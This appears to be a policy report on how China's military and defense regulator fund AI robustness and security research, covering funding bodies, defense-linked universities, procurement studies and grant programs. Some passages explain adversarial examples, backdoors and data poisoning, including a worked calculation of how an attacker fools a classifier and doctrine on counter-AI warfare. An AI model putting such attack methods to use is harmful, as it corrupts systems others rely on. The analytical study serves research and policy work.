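# Defense and national-security funding of AI robustness and security research in China

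## How military money reaches AI research in China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, funds AI research, including work on how opponents can fool or corrupt AI systems and how owners can protect and control them. Researchers usually classify this work as robustness and security. Some of it takes place at the PLA's own institutes and some at universities with mostly civilian staff. The university researchers publish in the same English-language journals and conferences as other researchers, and a grant number in the acknowledgments may be the only sign of a military sponsor.

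The PLA has clear reasons to fund research on AI robustness and security. A drone that identifies vehicles by camera is of little use if an opponent can fool it with a coat of paint, and knowing how to fool cameras is useful in itself. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises the U.S. Congress, Stokes (2024) expected China's growing cyber capabilities to include "adversarial AI", meaning attempts to disrupt an opponent's AI systems. It is less clear whether such work also prepares Chinese researchers to control much more capable AI, since fooling a camera and steering a powerful general-purpose system are different problems.

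### Adversarial examples, backdoors and alignment

Most current AI systems are machine-learning models, whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. A person might still see a tank in an altered photograph that the model labels "bus". When the attacker alters a physical object instead, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle that a camera then films, researchers call it a physical adversarial attack.

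A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 pixels, multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products to get a score, and labels the picture "tank" if the score is above zero. Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.5 and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The attacker lowers the score most by reducing every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raising every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 times the size of the weight, so the total drop is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5. A picture that scored 3 now scores −2. With the logistic function, the usual way to turn such a score into a probability, the probability of "tank" falls from 95% to 12%.

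Random noise does far less damage than an attacker. If sensor noise changes each input by 0.01, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel. With every weight at size 0.5, the score then typically moves by about 0.01 × 0.5 × √1,000, or 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore pass every test with noisy pictures and still fail against an attacker. Deep neural networks stack many layers of such sums with a non-linear step between them, so they do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but over small changes they behave enough like linear classifiers for attackers to exploit the same effect. The attacker in the example also knows the weights. Attackers who do not know them often train their own model for the same task, and the examples that fool it frequently fool the target as well.

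Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are altered, noisy or hostile. Researchers commonly report it as the share of test inputs the model still gets right under a particular attack of a particular strength, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack and its strength are also given. The standard defense, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

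A backdoor is hidden behavior planted in a model and activated by a chosen trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor can score normally on every ordinary test but misclassify any picture with a small yellow square in one corner. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that it learns something wrong. An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor or merely to make the model worse. Both threats grow when an organization builds on outside data or models, as nearly all now do.

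Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is very capable. It can fail without an attacker if training produces a system with the wrong aims, and such a system may still be perfectly robust. The distinction is somewhat less clear for language models, because a user who talks a model out of its safety training is an attacker in the robustness sense and has also exposed a weakness in its alignment. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether a Chinese laboratory works on preventing attacks or accidents.

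### The military commission, its departments and the regulator

Communist Party leader Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. Two CMC offices matter most for research money. The Science and Technology Commission promotes research on emerging technologies for military use and dates from January 2016, according to Wikipedia's *Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission*. The Equipment Development Department handles the development and purchase of weapons and other equipment.

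In practice the division of labor looks loose. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, describes a procurement website where the Equipment Development Department has advertised the PLA's requirements since 2015 to attract new bidders. It also describes the department's joint fund, about which little is public. The Science and Technology Commission set up a "rapid response small group" in 2017, probably modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The group began in Shenzhen and later added units in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi. It issues calls for commercial technology, organizes competitions and asks for delivery on short timelines. Grants from the CMC's offices can also go straight to a university team, and these appear in the funding line, the sentence in a paper that names its grants.

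The bodies that set priorities sit above these offices. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, names three: a small leading group inside the CMC for defense science, a party commission for work with both military and civilian uses, and the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023 and which deals mostly with civilian research. The Ministry of Science and Technology acts as secretariat to the 2023 commission. It also oversees the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian fund whose grants are listed in many Chinese AI papers. Military grants and Natural Science Foundation grants therefore come through separate chains of command, both of which end with Xi.

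The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which is outside the PLA, regulates China's defense industry. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is also responsible for telecommunications, software and electronics. SASTIND oversees the state-owned companies that build China's nuclear weapons, aircraft, missiles and warships, and it says its top priority is to keep the army supplied. It also supports laboratories and whole fields of study at universities.

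The PLA also does research itself. The National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institution, both report to the CMC. The academy has set up an institute for defense innovation with one center for artificial intelligence and another for unmanned systems. Kania notes that the institute has recruited growing numbers of civilians, and that in 2018 the academy signed an agreement on joint projects with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main civilian research body. She finds the results of such partnerships hard to evaluate.

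### The Seven Sons

Seven universities that have long served the defense industry without belonging to the PLA are known in China and abroad as the Seven Sons of National Defense: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024) describes them as neither civilian universities nor purely military academies. Their position comes from the Soviet system that China copied after 1949, in which ministries ran their own universities. A national defense commission took over the original seven in 1961; two have since left the list and two others have joined. When the government moved most universities away from the ministries in 1999, the Seven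 Sons stayed where they were, and in 2008 they passed to the new Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

Foreign accounts often place the Seven Sons under SASTIND instead of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University corrected this point in March 2024 in *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*. Murphy found a single Chinese primary source that names SASTIND as the supervisor and many that name the ministry. He adds that one deputy minister oversees SASTIND while another deals with universities. Because the ministry also regulates telephone networks and software, it can fund a university for non-military reasons, so its support alone does not make a project military. The same cannot be assumed of SASTIND's support. In 2016 SASTIND described the Seven Sons as "military engineering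 universities" and said that it concentrated its support for higher education on them, but did not make clear what that support was.

The best-known figures on how much of the Seven Sons' work serves defense come from Joske (2019), *China Defence Universities Tracker*. The report was written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian Department of Defence partly funds. The seven universities spent 13.79 billion yuan on research in 2016, about half of it on defense by Joske's estimate. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 1.973 billion yuan on defense research in 2018, or 52% of its research budget, and the share at Beihang was roughly 60%. Joske also cites a Chinese study that estimated that more than half of the academics at these universities had worked on defense projects. Using the universities' employment data, CSET found that three quarters of the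 recruits whom China's state-owned defense companies took from leading universities in 2019 came from the Seven Sons.

Joske concludes that it would be more accurate to call these institutions "defence universities" than civilian ones. Murphy accepts that the ties raise the risk for foreign partners but wants outsiders to judge by project, person and field. The figures are consistent with both positions. Any given engineer at Beihang has probably done some defense work, but at least two fifths of the research money goes to something else, so a single paper's purpose can't be inferred from its authors' affiliation. The figures are also old, and ASPI has since expanded the tracker, which covered more than 180 civilian and military institutions in 2025.

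NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the PLA barred three of the Seven Sons from its procurement over alleged bid-rigging in military research projects, despite their close ties to the military. NTD relies on notices that The Epoch Times reviewed, and both outlets are hostile to the Chinese government, so the report needs stronger confirmation.

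### Military-civil fusion

The Seven Sons inherited their defense ties from the 1950s and 1960s. Other universities acquired or deepened theirs more recently, under a policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and talent that Chinese officials call military-civil fusion. Joske traces its promotion to President Hu Jintao in 2007. According to Kania, earlier efforts had stalled because nobody at the top coordinated them and the defense industry let in few newcomers. Xi made fusion a national strategy. The party, the cabinet and the CMC issued a joint opinion on it in 2016, and a new central commission for fusion, directed by Xi, first met in 2017. A strategy outline reportedly followed in 2018, but the government has never published it in full.

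Since 2023 Xi has promoted a broader concept, "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", which Cheung shortens to national strategic integration. Cheung regards it as bigger and bolder than military-civil fusion, but says very little is public about how it works. Kania, writing in the same year, treated the phrase as the stated goal of fusion, and Cheung traces the idea to 2017. The idea's status may therefore have changed more than its content, and neither account suggests that the change has loosened the ties between universities and the military.

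Defense money has reached universities mainly through "joint construction" agreements. SASTIND signs one with the body that supervises a university, such as the Ministry of Education or a province. It then helps the university set up defense laboratories, pays for research in designated defense fields and makes it easier for the university to join military projects. Joske counted 101 such agreements since 1999, at least 38 of them from 2016 alone, covering 61 universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University. The funding per field can be modest. One university expected about 7 million yuan to develop each designated discipline. Murphy cautions that the term also covers civilian agreements. Joint construction began in Guangdong in the early 1990s as a way for central and local governments to run universities together, and the ministries of agriculture and health have also used it. An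 agreement therefore indicates a defense link only if SASTIND or a military body is a party to it.

Joske also found more than 160 defense laboratories inside civilian universities. The best-funded are the national defense science and technology key laboratories, which the PLA and SASTIND supervise together. China had 74 of them by 2009, and Joske located 39 at civilian universities. He also identified 36 lower-ranking national defense key discipline laboratories and 53 laboratories under a defense program of the Ministry of Education. The English affiliation on a paper often doesn't show the defense connection. A national defense science and technology key laboratory often appears as a "national key laboratory", and the education ministry's defense laboratories usually appear as ordinary Ministry of Education laboratories, sometimes labeled "B-category". Shanghai Jiao Tong University and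 Peking University, for instance, jointly run a National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Micro/Nano Fabrication that the PLA established in 1996.

By November 2017, more than 150 universities held security credentials for secret weapons projects. Joske identified eight with the highest grade, roughly equal to a top-secret clearance. Murphy notes that some of the research done under these credentials is never published. Open papers on attacking or defending AI therefore show only part of what the military funds, and outsiders don't know how the rest differs.

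Fusion is incomplete. Joske says that barriers remain between the military and the rest of society. Kania expects only a limited share of Chinese technology companies to work with the PLA in the near term. She writes that the state could force a company to hand over technology but has relied mainly on incentives, and that local governments do not necessarily invest the large sums they announce for fusion. Stokes calls the scope of the policy "ambiguous in practice". The policy explains why military money can reach almost any strong engineering department in China, but it is not evidence that a particular department received any.

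### Telling the connections apart

The labels "PLA paper" and "military AI research" are often applied to papers whose military connections differ greatly in strength. This report uses three terms to distinguish them. A paper is military-funded if its funding line names a military grant. It is military-staffed if at least one author works or trained at a PLA body, whatever grants the paper lists. It is military-linked if its authors' institution has formal defense ties but there is no evidence of a military grant or a PLA author.

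A hypothetical paper on detecting backdoors in image classifiers has two authors at Beihang and one at the Academy of Military Sciences, and its only listed grant is from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The paper is military-staffed, but its funding is civilian. An analyst who sees the academy's name and reports that the PLA funded the work wrongly implies that a military office judged the topic worth funding. Ten such mistakes would suggest a military program on backdoors that may not exist. An analyst who looks only at the funding line would classify the paper as civilian and miss that a PLA employee helped write it and can take the method back to work.

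If the example paper had no author from the academy, it would be only military-linked, and the case for a military purpose would rest on Beihang's general ties. It would be military-funded if it had a grant from the CMC's Science and Technology Commission instead of the civilian one, even if all three authors taught at a university with no defense laboratory. A paper can be both military-funded and military-staffed, in which case both facts need stating.

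The labels can misrepresent a paper's military ties. A paper counts as military-staffed if one author took a doctorate at the National University of Defense Technology fifteen years ago and now works for a private company, though the connection may be slight, so it matters whether an author works at a PLA body now or only studied at one. Many funding lines list several grants without specifying which paid for what, so a military grant beside four civilian ones shows that the PLA contributed but not how much. Funding lines also do not normally cover money that a university receives as an institution. If SASTIND pays for a laboratory's equipment and a student there writes a paper under a civilian grant, the paper counts only as military-linked, even though defense money bought the computers that trained the model.

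## What the Chinese military asks for: contracts, journals and doctrine

A paper's funding line shows what the PLA paid for, but two other kinds of document give a better idea of what it wants: articles in which officers and defense engineers discuss AI, and notices of what the PLA wants to buy or has bought. CSET researchers have published four studies of such documents since 2021, one based on journal articles and three on procurement notices. In the study of journal articles, the researchers suggested that the PLA plans to exploit weaknesses in American systems but has no clear plan for dealing with the same weaknesses in its own. The three procurement studies allow a partial check of that suggestion.

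### Counter-AI warfare

Chinese leaders call the military's adoption of AI "intelligentization" (智能化). It is the last of three overlapping phases, after the introduction of modern machinery and then of networks and data. Xi told the PLA to speed it up in 2017. Bresnick notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that the PLA has published no official guidance on how AI fits into the concept and keeps its definitions purposely vague.

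Military textbooks and officers' articles give more detail. Many build on an idea called systems destruction, in which an army wins by disabling the networks that connect the enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons, without having to destroy its forces one by one. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) cites an electronic-warfare textbook from the National University of Defense Technology that describes how a break in American communications could paralyze everything that depends on them. Two professors at the PLA's National Defense University extended the idea to AI, calling information and algorithms "key strategic resources" in a networked force and predicting that both sides would fight over them. Other officers consider the U.S. military vulnerable to data poisoning. Fedasiuk writes in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*,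 an opinion article about the study, that they have called data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of the American plan to link all its forces in one command network.

In 2025 PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, described operations against an enemy's AI as counter-AI warfare. They target the data the AI takes in, the algorithms that process it, and the computing power that runs the algorithms.

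If a drone finds vehicles by camera and sends its pictures to a server for analysis, an opponent can attack the data with decoys, or by slipping mislabeled pictures into the training set long before the war. The opponent might attack the algorithm by computing an adversarial example. To attack the computing power, the opponent can jam the link to the server, bomb the building, or release so many decoys that the server falls behind. Jamming and bombing require no knowledge of AI, so an army can do much of counter-AI warfare with weapons it already has, and its spending on the subject need not look like AI research.

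PLA Daily also called for training commanders to overrule the PLA's own machines when they are wrong. An officer who has watched a targeting aid make 200 correct calls will tend to accept the next one, and an enemy may wait until then to deceive the system. The advice is consistent with China's public position on autonomous weapons, which formally favors a ban. But a newspaper article sets no requirements and provides no funding, so it is evidence of how the military talks about the problem, not of what it has done.

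### What Chinese experts say about their own systems

Bresnick found that Chinese defense experts also worry about their own side's AI. He searched China's main database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI or machine learning with weapons, nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. He read the 130 relevant ones and found that 59 discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA staff wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defense industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The rest had other authors or gave no affiliation.

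Several authors warned that neural networks trained on too little data generalize poorly and remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Others feared that an enemy could contaminate training data or tamper with an algorithm, and noted that larger datasets are harder to guard. An army may also never learn that an enemy has entered its networks, which makes it harder to trust any of the AI's output.

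The remedies they proposed come mostly from ordinary computer security. They include software that looks for vulnerabilities, networks that keep working when parts of them fail, "zero-trust" systems that check every user and device each time, and blockchains, which make later changes to stored records easy to detect. These would help against an intruder who edits a training set, but not against a picture that was mislabeled before it reached the database or a tank with a misleading pattern painted on its roof.

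The authors also doubted the quality of the data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitized it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors that recorded it. A model trained on exercises could therefore go untested against serious deception until it was used in a war.

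Testing might expose such weaknesses, but the authors had little confidence in the PLA's methods. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may meet, and the tests are expensive and can be dangerous. The authors also complained that the PLA lacked testing standards. Some wanted standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles, and others wanted dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. One proposal was to test every component separately and then as part of the whole, so a drone would have to pass both alone and in a swarm.

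The lack of standards goes beyond testing. Several authors wrote that standardization of intelligent weapons was at an early stage, and one complained of development in "scattered and chaotic conditions". They asked for common rules on algorithms, data, communications and evaluation. Without them, results from different laboratories are hard to compare, and a buyer cannot easily require robustness in a contract and check that the supplier has delivered it.

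Much of this concern is about winning, since unreliable weapons perform poorly and soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all. But many authors also feared that systems nobody can explain, predict or control might start a war, escalate one, or kill civilians and friendly troops. At least one explicitly urged caution in using AI for military purposes. The worry about losing control is the closest these articles come to the problem of alignment, although it concerns targeting aids and autonomous weapons, not general-purpose models that pursue aims of their own.

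Bresnick's method may overstate the concern. Because Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticizing the PLA, he counted a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the author thought the PLA weak in it. That is reasonable, but academics everywhere recommend more work on their own subjects. Censorship has the opposite effect, since the bluntest articles may never have been published. His search terms also favored articles about weapons and nuclear stability, where authors are likely to dwell on danger, yet more than half of the 130 articles raised none of the kinds of obstacles he was looking for. Many authors had no access to secret programs, and Bresnick does not claim that their views influence the PLA. He also finds that the U.S. military faces many of the same problems. The articles show that the weaknesses of AI are common knowledge among Chinese defense specialists,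 including some in uniform.

### What the PLA bought

The 2020 contracts show little sign of these worries. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy collected 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published from late March to early December that year, including 18,354 public announcements of equipment contracts. They searched the names of those contracts for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for ordinary factory machinery, leaving 343.

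They then sorted the contracts by use. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles accounted for 121, intelligence and surveillance for 63, maintenance and logistics for 38, and information and electronic warfare for 29. Training, command and target recognition together accounted for 51, and the rest fit no category. None of the seven categories covers testing or protecting AI. The U.S. Defense Department, by contrast, lists testing and verification as one of its four areas of work on autonomy.

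In his opinion article, Fedasiuk went further and wrote that none of the roughly 350 contracts "focus on building resilient networks or secure datasets". He concluded that the PLA would probably struggle to protect its training data in a war and urged the United States to fund research on attacking Chinese AI.

One contract in the study seems to conflict with the first half of that sentence. In November 2020 the Strategic Support Force, which then ran the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare, hired the company EverSec to supply an AI platform that would detect cyber threats and give early warning of them. The sentence may still be true if an early-warning system doesn't count as a resilient network, but the PLA was clearly buying AI to defend its networks. Fedasiuk and colleagues say, more carefully, that it is "not clear" how the PLA will protect its networks against the kinds of attack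 it plans to use on others. They suggest that the PLA may rely more on AI built into individual vehicles or satellites, which can work when the network fails.

The EverSec platform uses AI to guard computers and would not protect an AI model. Neither would an automated code-testing platform that the Academy of Military Sciences ordered in March 2020. Code-testing tools look for mistakes in programs, but a model's backdoor sits in its weights, so the code that runs it can be faultless. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe no contract among the 343 that is aimed at adversarial examples, poisoned data or backdoored models.

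The contracts were also small. The 205 with a published price averaged about $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million. The researchers assume that the big programs are classified or otherwise missing.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) identified a much larger set, 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They searched for hundreds of Chinese terms, including "adversarial training", "malicious sample" and "explainability", and checked the results with a language model. A contract with one of those terms in its name would therefore have had a good chance of being included. But they were studying who supplies the PLA, and did not publish a breakdown by subject.

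They found 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that had won at least twice. State-owned companies won the largest contracts, while 243 firms that reported no state ownership won the most contracts (764). The Seven Sons won 114. Universities without well-known defense ties also won contracts for military work, and two of the awards to civilian universities were for work close to the subject of robustness.

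One contract went to Beijing Jiaotong University for a module that analyzes uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning and an environment for verifying it. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. Such a system can act with complete confidence in a situation unlike anything in its training, so estimating its uncertainty helps a user decide when not to rely on it. McFaul and colleagues think the contract was probably meant to support robustness assessments.

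The other went to Tsinghua University, for software that generates what the researchers translate as "AI adversarial virtual targets" for drones. They suggest that it could stress-test drones' targeting systems. The published title is ambiguous because *duikang* (对抗) means "adversarial" in machine learning and "confrontation" in ordinary military use. The software might produce images designed to fool a Chinese drone's camera so that engineers can fix it, or simulated enemies for a training exercise. It might also help somebody learn to fool foreign drones.

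### Protecting networks and protecting models

Requests for proposals usually reveal more than award notices because the buyer has to describe what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers translated the requests with a language model, read a large subset themselves and compared it with the Chinese originals. Most had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which the researchers take as a sign of experiments and prototypes.

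The PLA asked for a good deal of protection. The requests nearest to AI security differ, however, in what they would protect:

| What the PLA asked for | What it would protect |
|---|---|
| Systems that detect and block intrusions and destroy viruses | Computer networks |
| AI tools that detect "cyber backdoors" | Computer networks |
| An "active cyber defense" platform that lures intruders into decoy systems and traces them | Computer networks |
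| Tests of encryption that is meant to withstand quantum computers | Stored and transmitted data |
| Algorithms that counteract enemy jamming | Radio links |
| Software that detects deepfakes, meaning AI-made or altered images and video | People who might believe them |
| Face recognition with "anti-spoofing features" | A recognition system, against impostors |

The "cyber backdoor" in the second row normally means a hidden way into a computer system, and a tool that finds one would not detect a backdoor planted in a model. Probasco and colleagues describe no request for tools to find backdoors in models, clean poisoned training data, or harden models against adversarial examples.

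The PLA's request for face recognition with anti-spoofing comes closest to asking for robustness research. Anti-spoofing defends a model against physical attacks, such as an impostor holding a photograph or mask up to the camera. Another request sought better recognition of camouflaged people, which also means coping with an opponent's attempts to deceive a camera. In both cases the PLA asked for a product that works under deception, not a study of why such products fail. A supplier could meet such a request by adding an infrared sensor, leaving the model as vulnerable as before.

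The study has gaps that bear directly on this question. The researchers left most requests about robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites, engineering and training for later publications, and a request to test whether a drone's navigation can withstand false signals might well be among them. They did not count requests by technique or by military task, because some were too vague and others covered several at once, so nobody can calculate from the study how much of the demand was for attack and how much for defense. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check a classification. The 2025 and 2026 studies use the same methods on notices from the same two years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

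### Does the PLA prefer attack to defense?

The first evidence for this view is that PLA officers publish detailed accounts of how to cripple American networks. The 2020 contracts are consistent with this. Many of the 29 for information and electronic warfare were for jamming or blinding an enemy's sensors, with products such as drones that carry microwave jammers, while Fedasiuk found none devoted to resilient networks or secure datasets.

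The later requests weaken the part of this argument about networks, because by 2023 and 2024 the PLA was openly seeking network defense. It may have changed its priorities after 2020, or the longer texts of the requests may show an interest that the short contract titles of 2020 did not. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers describe no procurement requests to protect AI models against tampering, or for software that would craft adversarial examples against an enemy's models or poison its training data. The offensive requests are for jamming, hacking, deepfakes and tracking. These could all serve counter-AI warfare, since an AI system cut off from its sensors is useless, but a military would want them even if its enemies had no AI. The procurement records therefore give little support to the claim that the PLA puts attacks on AI ahead of protecting its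 own. That claim has to rest on published articles, and Chinese defense experts have also written about their own side's weaknesses.

The absence of defensive contracts suggests that they were rare only if the public notices are a fair sample. If protecting AI models made up 1% of the PLA's AI contracts, the chance of finding no such contract among 343 chosen at random would be about 3% (0.99^343), so finding none in 2020 would be good evidence that the true share was lower. But suppose that only one such contract in ten was recognizable in public, because the PLA had classified the others, named them vaguely or included the protection in larger purchases. Researchers would then find none about 70% of the time, and the absence would be very weak evidence.

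Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the PLA and defense companies classified roughly an eighth of the contract awards in the 2020 collection. They classified more than half of the notices announcing technology requirements, which show the gaps the military wants filled. A military would not advertise a weakness in a missile's target recognition, because an enemy could use the notice to exploit it.

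Secrecy does not fully explain the lack of published requests for better defenses against adversarial examples, though. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how openly the PLA asked for sensitive things, including help with orbital warfare and offensive cyber operations. A military willing to publish those requests could presumably have published one for such defenses, at least in general terms. The lack of requests is therefore some evidence against a large and urgent effort to buy these defenses, but almost none against a small or secret one.

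There may also have been little to buy. Most of these notices sought equipment or prototypes that a company could deliver within months, and no company could sell a dependable defense against adversarial examples in 2020 or 2024. Adversarial training helps against the attacks used in training but often fails against others. Militaries normally fund research on problems that have no finished solution, and Fedasiuk and colleagues note that much of the PLA's AI spending probably goes to research and development instead of purchases. A grant to a university laboratory would appear in any of the three procurement collections only if the PLA had also issued it as a contract.

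## Grants from the Central Military Commission and how they appear in papers

Researchers who study why classifiers fail can apply for research grants from the PLA, even though they have no product to sell it. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission and its Equipment Development Department run separate programs with confusingly similar names. SASTIND, the civilian regulator of the defense industry, runs several more. University research offices pass the calls for proposals on to their staff, and some post them online. The calls list the value of a grant and often its number, but they contain much less information about AI security.

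### The 173 Program

The 173 Program, also known as the basic strengthening plan, pays for early-stage defense research. According to Nanchang Hangkong University's *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), a grant guide for the university's staff, the program's technical field fund supports work on new principles, concepts and methods, mainly by teams whose leader is under 45. An ordinary project gets up to 1 million yuan and a key project 2 to 3 million, for no more than three years. The guide also lists the Science and Technology Commission's rapid response group, which looks for commercial technology, as part of the 173 Program. The group takes applications all year and handles them in batches.

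The 2022 round had 403 research topics, of which only 19 were open, 295 were in class A and 89 were in class B. The university does not define the two classes but lists them separately from the open topics, so they were presumably restricted. The first field listed is "military intelligence" (军事智能), which here means AI for military use, not spying.

The guide gives no starting date for the program, which is probably related to an older "defense 973" program. *部属高校教育事业发展规划* (2016), a five-year plan for ministry-run universities on the Chinese government's website, reports that those universities took on more than 40 "defense 973" projects between 2011 and 2015. The civilian 973 Program, which paid for basic research, has since become part of the science ministry's National Key R&D Program.

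The letters JCJQ in a grant number may indicate the 173 Program, because they are the initials of *jichu jiaqiang*, Chinese for "basic strengthening". But the Nanchang guide gives no format for the fund's numbers, so it is safer to count the grant as military only if the program's name appears beside the letters.

A funding line may also name the National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone. Nanchang's guide has no entry for the Special Zone, though it covers programs as narrow as an aircraft-engine company's fund for joint work with universities. The words "national defense" don't identify the funder, because they also appear in the names of SASTIND's programs.

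### Equipment pre-research

The Equipment Development Department pays for research done before the development of a particular weapon. Its 2017 rules for reviewing proposals under the 2016–2020 five-year plan, *“十三五”装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范*, divide the money by technology readiness, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). The "field fund" covers levels 1 to 3, and the "shared technology" program covers levels 4 to 6, where a team has to turn an idea into a working prototype. Most research on adversarial examples would belong in the field fund, since nobody has a dependable defense to build a prototype around.

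The Equipment Development Department's field fund and the 173 Program's technical field fund have different sponsors but are easy to confuse, especially in English.

Reviewers judge the field fund's ordinary projects only on anonymous written proposals. Key projects and shared-technology projects also go to a panel of 9 to 13 experts, at least half of them drawn at random from the department's pool. Applicants need security credentials only for classified topics, so a university with no defense laboratory can compete for the unclassified ones. Its reputation should not affect the smaller, ordinary grants, because those proposals are anonymous.

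Northwest University (2018), a civilian university in Xi'an, posted a list of field-fund topics that the military had published that August. The list divides the topics into ordinary and key projects, as the department's rules do. The funding cap was 500,000 yuan (about $75,000 at the time) for ordinary projects and ranged from 2 to 3.5 million yuan for key projects. Each topic has an 11-digit number beginning with 614, a purpose, targets, and usually the number of teams the military planned to fund. Under topic 61400010106, for example, the military sought three teams to model combat behavior with deep neural networks and reinforcement learning.

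Zhejiang Gongshang University's *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单* is a later list of equipment pre-research topics for information systems that several services share. Its 66 open topics have 11-digit numbers beginning with 315 and run for two or three years. Funding is higher, from 1.5 million yuan for a device that warns a soldier by touch to 20 million yuan for a processor. Nearly all require readiness levels of 4 to 6.

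Nanchang's guide lists two smaller funding routes on the PLA's equipment procurement website. Through "Rapid support", researchers under 40 can receive 200,000 to 500,000 yuan to test a risky idea for 6 to 12 months, then 1 to 2 million yuan for a second stage if the idea passes an evaluation. "Huiyan Action" funds inventions that already work in principle and could go into equipment, with up to 10 million yuan for the most mature. Applicants may come from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, private companies or local state-owned firms, but the invention must not have been in a competition for equipment research before.

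### Defense money from outside the commission

SASTIND's money supports the defense industry but does not come from the PLA. Beijing Institute of Technology's *国防科工局科研项目* (2022), an outline of procedures for the university's staff, names six SASTIND programs, including the National Defense Basic Scientific Research Plan, early research for civilian spaceflight, and the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel. An AI researcher is most likely to use the first of these. Its name resembles that of the basic strengthening plan, and an author could easily translate either into English as "defense basic research program".

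A 2018 call under the SASTIND plan, *国防科技工业强基工程基础研究与前沿技术项目指南* (2018), had six themes, including intelligent detection, recognition and autonomous control, and "highly reliable information security", as translated in CSET's *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry* (2018). Private companies applied through their provincial defense-industry office, and universities through their supervising ministry or other body. SASTIND told applicants to coordinate with civilian and military programs and to submit each project through only one channel.

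The national defense science and technology key laboratories answer to both the PLA and SASTIND. At the end of 2015, the universities in the government's five-year plan had 21 of these and 19 of the lower-ranking discipline laboratories. When a paper credits such a laboratory's fund, the laboratory's name shows a defense link, but not whether the PLA or SASTIND provided the money.

A grant that looks entirely civilian can also have a defense partner. The NSAF Joint Fund belongs to the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. An author may list an NSAF grant simply as a Natural Science Foundation grant. In their history *Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund*, Wang, Li and colleagues, who are staff of the two bodies, call the fund a model for "requirement-led" basic research.

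| Program | Sponsor | Size of one project | Number in the published calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 Program, technical field fund | CMC Science and Technology Commission | Up to 1 million yuan; key projects 2–3 million | Not in Nanchang's guide |
| Equipment pre-research, field fund | CMC Equipment Development Department | Up to 500,000 yuan in 2018; key projects 2–3.5 million | 11 digits beginning 614 |
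| Equipment pre-research, shared information systems | CMC Equipment Development Department | 1.5–20 million yuan in 2022 | 11 digits beginning 315 |
| National Defense Basic Scientific Research Plan | SASTIND | Not in the 2018 call's general terms | Not in the 2018 call's general terms |

### Calls on AI security

None of the 66 topics on the 2022 list concerns attacks on AI models. Six concern the security of software, chips or data, with a combined budget of 29.4 million yuan. They include computers that can withstand attacks on flawed software, tools that find flaws in processors, and protection against tampering with operating systems.

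One of the six is close to machine learning. The goal is to let several organizations analyze data and train models together while each keeps its own data encrypted. Encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't protect against data poisoning, and if anything makes it harder to detect, because participants can't inspect each other's data.

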